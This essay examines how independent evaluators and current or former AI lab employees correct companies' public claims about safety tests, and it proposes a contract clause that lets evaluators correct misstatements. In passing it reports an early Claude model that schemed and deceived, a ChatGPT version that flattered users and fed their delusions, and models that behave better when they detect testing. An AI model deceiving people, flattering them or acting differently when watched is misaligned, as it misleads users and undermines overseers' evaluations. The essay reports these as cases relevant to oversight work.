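Anthropic published Apollo Research's best-known unfavourable result in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that advice, but an evaluator whose findings appear only in a developer's document depends on the developer to describe them fairly.

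The American government's testing centre signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to the announcement, the agreements covered access to new models before and after release, joint research, and feedback to the companies on safety. The centre and its British counterpart then published evaluations of one model from each company. A government institute doesn't need the developer's money to publish, but it still has to protect information the developer gave it in confidence.

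Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. It also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. Closer access helps an evaluator spot misstatements, but it also makes more of what the evaluator knows confidential, so the right to correct misstatements becomes more important.

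Industry and government bodies have started to write guidance on outside evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, says that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise. But a confirmation is worth much less if the evaluator could not have published the opposite result. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, issued a best-practice document that calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI.

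According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withhold details that could help someone misuse a model, such as successful attacks or data about dangerous weapons. A correction can follow the same rule, since the public needs to know that the safeguards failed but doesn't need instructions for defeating them.

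### When an evaluator's number contradicts a company's

In May 2026, METR publicly objected to the evidence in Anthropic's risk report, a correction both sides had expected. A less comfortable example involves Epoch AI, a research group that created a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored above 25% on the test. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch ran the test itself and published a score of about 10%.

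Epoch avoided accusing OpenAI of misreporting. It said that OpenAI might have used more computing power and that the two tests used different sets of questions. The public version of o3 also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. A mathematics score has little to do with safety, but the same method would suit a safety finding. Epoch needed no confidential information because it tested a product that was on sale, and it could publish its result and possible explanations without judging anyone's honesty.

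OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to much of it, but its contract with Epoch prevented Epoch from disclosing this until around the time OpenAI announced o3. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the questions did not know who was paying. Epoch later said that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. After signing the contract, it was in a weak position to negotiate for that right.

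### A clause for corrections

None of METR's notes gives it an explicit right to respond when someone misdescribes its work months later. A clause that did so could combine the pollsters' exception for serious distortions with the warnings that an auditor gives before withdrawing a report. It might have these terms:

1. The clause applies when the developer, or anyone speaking for it, publicly describes the evaluator's findings in a way that they contradict or do not support, and the error could affect a reasonable person's decision.
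2. The evaluator sends the developer the statement and the finding that contradicts it. The developer then has five working days to publish a correction, or less if someone is about to make an important decision that relies on the claim.
3. If the developer does not correct the claim, the evaluator may say publicly what was wrong and what it found, in no more detail than the developer's own claim. It does not need approval.
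4. The evaluator may not reveal prompts, methods of attack, technical designs or personal information, and it must say that it is withholding details.
5. If the developer objects that even this would be dangerous, an independent reviewer whom both sides named in the contract decides within two working days. Until then the evaluator may publish only one agreed sentence: "This statement does not accurately describe our findings, and nobody should rely on it."
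6. The developer may not sue the evaluator or its staff, or cut off their access, because of a correction that follows these terms. The right continues after the contract ends.

The third term matters most, because it lets the evaluator correct a public claim in as much detail as the company used. If the chief executive says that testing "found no way" to get dangerous help, the evaluator may answer that some attempts succeeded. If he says that only 2 of 200 attempts succeeded, it may answer that the number was 14. The company has little ground to complain that the true version is secret, because he chose to discuss the result at that level of detail when he could have said nothing.

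The agreed sentence in the fifth term protects more of the developer's confidential information. If an executive gives a wrong estimate of a model's time horizon, for instance, outsiders learn from the sentence that the estimate is wrong but not whether the true one is higher or lower. But if an executive falsely says that evaluators "found no way" to do something, the sentence reveals that they did find one. The developer has to accept this when it signs the contract.

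If an official, rather than the developer, misdescribes a confidential evaluation, the developer has not given up any secrecy. The evaluator should be free to publish the agreed sentence at once, but should need the developer's consent to publish the figure itself.

Developers may worry that an evaluator would use the clause to argue about words like "robust". The first term rules that out where competent people could reasonably disagree, and the reviewer could also settle disputes about whether the clause applies. A harder problem, which troubled the Hugging Face investigators, is that developers may respond to strict terms by not inviting outsiders at all, and no contract can force a company to sign another one the next year. But the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have now pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators,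 and they need someone to agree to do the work.

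## What happened when AI staff disputed their companies' claims

Before testing begins, an evaluator can negotiate what it may say, but employees usually sign the terms the company gives them. OpenAI presented its strictest terms to employees when they left. After leaving the company, Daniel Kokotajlo, Miles Brundage and Steven Adler publicly disputed particular claims. Other objections to what Sam Altman said about safety approvals stayed inside the company for months or years.

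### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees a standard agreement with a strict non-disparagement clause, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing equity that had already vested. Vox broke the story that May and reported that former staff could not even admit the clause existed. An ordinary confidentiality agreement would still let a former red-teamer contradict the chief executive by quoting a published system card, but a non-disparagement clause makes that risky because it forbids even criticism that is true and already public.

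Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024. Roose (2024) reported in The New York Times that his refusal to sign put at risk equity he valued at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

After Vox's story, Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about the agreements. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and promised to drop the clause and release former staff from it. Within days, Vox published incorporation papers signed by Altman that gave the company broad powers to reclaim equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely.

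Nobody knows how many corrections the clause prevented, but because of it, the silence of former OpenAI staff before mid-2024 is not evidence that they agreed with what their executives said.

### Microsoft's test in India

In 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI staff believed contained the still unreleased GPT-4. The two companies had a joint deployment safety board to review new models for major risks before public release. Kokotajlo told Roose he had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely and did nothing to stop a wider release.

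Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this and said the India tests had not used any OpenAI model. In 2023 the company had told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That statement may well be true of 2020, but it didn't mention GPT-4.

Shaw reversed himself after Roose's article appeared. He said that "after more research", Microsoft had found that Bing ran a small test mixing in results from an early version of GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

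Kokotajlo had left OpenAI two months earlier and had no documents. He was repeating what colleagues had told him, which would not have met Richard De George's requirement for evidence that would convince an impartial observer. His charge succeeded because it was about a simple fact that Microsoft could check in its own records, and because a newspaper had put it to the company by name.

At first, though, the false denial cast doubt on Kokotajlo's complaint. Platformer noted that it was his only specific complaint in the article, reported that Microsoft denied it, and said the whistleblowers' charges felt thin. The NZ Herald still has an early version of Roose's story that includes the denial but not the reversal. An insider who corrects a company may therefore look wrong for some time, and some readers will never learn that she was right.

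Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for more powerful AI until 2024, later testified that the model tested in India did not itself present a huge risk. She objected because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Microsoft admitted the test more than a year after GPT-4 went on sale, so the correction came too late to protect anyone from that model.

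### The caution over GPT-2

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version, saying that people might misuse it. Many academics thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. In a March 2025 post on safety and alignment, OpenAI wrote that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at most mental work) to arrive in one sudden jump will treat today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and added, "This is the approach we took for GPT‑2." OpenAI now expected gradual progress and preferred to release models and learn from how people used them.

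Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, had left the previous autumn. He praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. He had helped discuss the model's release, and said that none of the caution was based on expecting sudden progress. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, just as it now recommended. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI did not reply to a request for comment, and the company does not appear to have changed the post.

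The public release dates support him. OpenAI published four versions of GPT-2 between February and November 2019, each larger than the last. Why the company was cautious is harder to establish. Brundage is a good witness to the reasons people gave in meetings he attended, but a colleague could have favoured the same delay because she did expect a sudden jump. The post described a past decision rather than a test result, so it was not strictly a misstatement of a safety finding.

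He thought the history mattered because if OpenAI taught its staff that the caution of 2019 had been a mistake, the standard in future would be that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". He said that if he still worked there, he would be asking why someone had written the post that way. Current employees may have asked, but if they did, outsiders have not heard the answer.

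Nolan also recalled a dispute over OpenAI's 2023 promise to give a fifth of its computing power to the team working on the control of superhuman AI. In May 2024, about six people familiar with the team told Fortune anonymously that it never got that much. OpenAI could have settled the dispute by publishing the team's actual share.

### Whether OpenAI had "mitigated" the harm

On 14 October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" affecting some ChatGPT users and would soon allow erotic content for verified adults. Adler led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, when the company banned such content partly because some users were forming intense attachments to chatbots. He left in late 2024 after four years at the company, according to Fortune (2025).

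Adler responded to Altman two weeks later in a New York Times essay, which DT Next's *Moral hazard* condenses. He argued that Altman had offered little evidence for the claim and that, given OpenAI's record, users had no reason to believe it without proof. He did not say he knew it was false. That spring, OpenAI had released and then withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that encouraged users' delusions. The company later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree, although Adler thought such a test would cost less than $10 in computing.

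In the week the essay appeared, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of crisis. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations that suggested suicidal planning, or 1.2 million people if there were 800 million weekly users. Adler welcomed the figures but said OpenAI had given none for earlier months, so nobody could tell whether things were improving. He asked for regular reports, perhaps every quarter.

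Altman's claim had some support. OpenAI said its updated model gave unsatisfactory answers in such conversations 65% to 80% less often than before. The MIT Media Lab, which had earlier worked with OpenAI to study heavy ChatGPT users, also found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises. Better answers in tests could justify the word "mitigate", which only means to lessen a problem, but they didn't show that fewer people were coming to harm, which is what a worried parent would take Altman to mean.

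Adler's essay therefore resembles METR's objection to the evidence in Anthropic's risk report more than it resembles a red-teamer's correction. He had been away for a year and had no test result that contradicted Altman. There is no sign that Altman withdrew the claim. OpenAI published its estimates before the essay appeared, so the essay cannot have prompted them.

The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom had the company's approval to speak while others insisted on anonymity. Their accounts included a disagreement over whether to nudge users to take breaks during very long sessions. Safety researchers got the idea from the earlier MIT study, but some colleagues thought that study was too small, and the company set the idea aside for months.

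### What Altman told his colleagues

In winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and learned that the safety board had approved only one. The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey tells the story in a book on OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from it. Altman also had not told the directors about the India test. By Hagey's account, they found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour meeting and asked about it.

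That employee's internal correction took a few seconds and reached people who could dismiss the chief executive, but few red-teamers can count on meeting a director in a hallway.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, more effectively challenged a claim by Sam Altman. Her account became public on 6 May 2026, when a court in Oakland watched her recorded testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its top lawyer, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the board. Asked under oath whether Altman had been telling the truth,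 as she understood it, she said no. On her account, the statement was false, but her testimony does not prove that Altman knew it was.

The directors fired Altman in November 2023, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no examples, so their announcement, like a withdrawal of association, did not show which statements they disputed. Most of the staff threatened to resign unless Altman returned, and he was back within five days. Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley left the board.

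Six months later, Toner said on a podcast that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that a law firm's review had found that concerns about product safety did not lead to the firing. Both accounts can be true, because directors may stop trusting what a chief executive tells them about safety checks without believing that any product is unsafe.

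McCauley told the same Oakland court that the directors "did not have a high degree of confidence at all" in the information they received. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner, Murati and others to attack Altman's credibility (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's suit that month (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The jurors were deciding whether OpenAI had wronged Musk by abandoning its non-profit mission, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told Murati about the lawyers.

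Murati's check changed how OpenAI handled a model before release, which none of the three public objections did. She could do this because she outranked nearly everyone involved and could send the model for review herself. Toner had formal power over Altman but depended on him for information, and the directors lost when they finally used that power. Altman had made these claims to colleagues, not the public, so nobody owed the public a correction at the time.

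People with less standing have fared worse at OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team studying superhuman AI, says the company formally warned him after he sent directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking, and has denied that his security concerns were the reason. Nathan Labenz, an outside red-teamer for GPT-4, thought the testing was inadequate. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he recalls that only half of the roughly 30 participants were engaged. He says that after he took his concerns to a director, OpenAI dropped him from the project for discussing the work with outsiders.

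### Resignations and warnings in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a series of posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". His claim was a general warning rather than a correction, because no single test result could confirm or refute it.

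Two current Anthropic employees then backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

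Hubinger's remark about the missing plan comes closest to a correction. If an Anthropic executive had told the public that the company had such a plan, someone in a position to know would have been directly contradicting them. But Hubinger was agreeing with a former colleague. His estimate didn't embarrass his chief executive either, since Dario Amodei had put the chance of AI going very badly at about 25% the year before. Hubinger still held his post in late November. His case shows that a current employee can say alarming things in public at a company whose leaders say similar things, but it is weak evidence of what would happen to someone who told reporters that Amodei had a number wrong.

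Amodei published an essay soon afterwards calling for the industry to slow down. Coxon and Hubinger may have influenced him, but other possible influences include the summer's break-ins by AI agents and a July letter in which more than 1,300 laboratory employees asked for ways to slow automated AI development.

David Robinson left OpenAI's safety team at the start of October and explained why in The Atlantic. He wrote that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed", and that AI laboratories should learn from nuclear power plants. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, reports that OpenAI replied by listing improvements to its security and monitoring. Robinson had led the team's transparency work, so he probably knew as well as anyone how the company described its tests. In the passages that Constantin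 quotes, he accuses the company of haste, not of misdescribing a result.

The concerns Axios reported in November came from more than 20 interviews about internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* relays that researchers and executives disagreed about how fast to proceed and whether people could keep control. These too were general warnings, but one bears on safety findings. Models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them and may behave better then, as the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam had said publicly in September. An executive who says that a model "passed its safety tests" might therefore report the result accurately and still mislead people about what it proves.

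### Google, Meta, xAI and a cabinet secretary

In December 2020, a current Google employee publicly contradicted an executive. The company had just parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Jeff Dean, then head of AI research, told staff that she had submitted the paper too late for its required review and that it "ignored too much relevant research". Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, replied on Twitter that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of their literature reviews. His reply revealed no secrets. Google's chief executive apologised for the distrust the affair had caused, but the company did not withdraw Dean's account.

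An insider who contradicts a company can also be wrong. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told The Washington Post that LaMDA, a chatbot he had been testing, was sentient. Google said its experts had reviewed his evidence and found that it did not support his claim, and most outside researchers agreed with the company. Google dismissed him the next month for breaking its confidentiality rules. Lemoine had first raised the matter within Google, so his case shows that a person can take the steps the cautious view recommends and still mislead the public.

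At Meta, the dispute was about a model's capability. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Meta's published results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different versions of the model for different tests. He had just left the company, and the results were nine months old. Meta had earlier denied a different charge, that it had trained the model on the test questions.

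Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at Musk's company xAI, lost his job over something much smaller. In February 2025 he posted a personal ranking of AI models for coding that put xAI's forthcoming Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's models. The post did not correct anyone's claims. He said the company told him to delete it or be fired because it revealed confidential information, and he resigned.

In autumn 2025 the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that it made clear that "American AI dominates". The centre had found that the best American model did better on almost every benchmark. "Dominates" is a boast, and a careful tester might have disliked it, but competent people could defend it, so researchers would not have had a duty to correct him.

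### What three cases out of three can prove

The table sets the disputes over specific claims side by side.

| Disputed claim | Who objected | What became of the claim | Known cost to the objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft used no OpenAI model in India | Kokotajlo, former employee | Microsoft retracted it | Put $1.7 million at risk by refusing to sign |
| OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 assumed sudden progress | Brundage, former employee | It appears to stand | None known |
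| OpenAI had mitigated serious mental health issues | Adler, former employee | It appears to stand | None known |
| Lawyers had exempted a model from review | Murati, current executive | The review went ahead | None known |
| The safety board had approved three GPT-4 features | Toner, current director | Directors fired Altman, then reinstated him | Her seat, after he returned |
| Gebru's paper broke Google's normal review rules | Le Roux, current employee | Google did not withdraw it | None known |
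| The evidence did not show that LaMDA was sentient | Lemoine, current employee | It stands, and most experts agree | His job |

All three public objections at OpenAI came from former staff, and only one led to a retraction. Even if these were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share made by former staff would run from about 29% to 100%, so current employees could still make most such objections. The interval for the share that lead to a retraction would run from about 1% to 91%. The real uncertainty is greater because the sample leaves out disputes that ended quietly.

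People who correct a company under their own names have often left it first, but current staff seem to speak out too. Google's two cases suggest this, and the many anonymous interviews add to the evidence, since current employees who want to keep their jobs have an obvious reason to talk to a reporter without giving their names.

The cases give a little more guidance about which claims companies will correct. Microsoft retracted a statement about whether a particular model had been part of a particular test. Brundage disputed a motive and Adler disputed whether the evidence was good enough, and a company can ignore both kinds of objection without being proved wrong. The claim "found no way" is much more like Microsoft's denial. A red-teamer who contradicted it would have a better chance of getting a correction than Brundage or Adler, particularly if a journalist asked the company to check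 its own records.

The consequences of speaking out are hard to compare because the speakers had different amounts to lose. Brundage and Adler no longer had OpenAI salaries to lose, and the company had abandoned the exit clause before they left. De Kraker gave up his job over a list of rankings. Staff who wait until they have left to speak don't risk their jobs, but their knowledge goes out of date. Laboratories now release new models every few months, so a former red-teamer can soon correct only claims about systems that the company has replaced.
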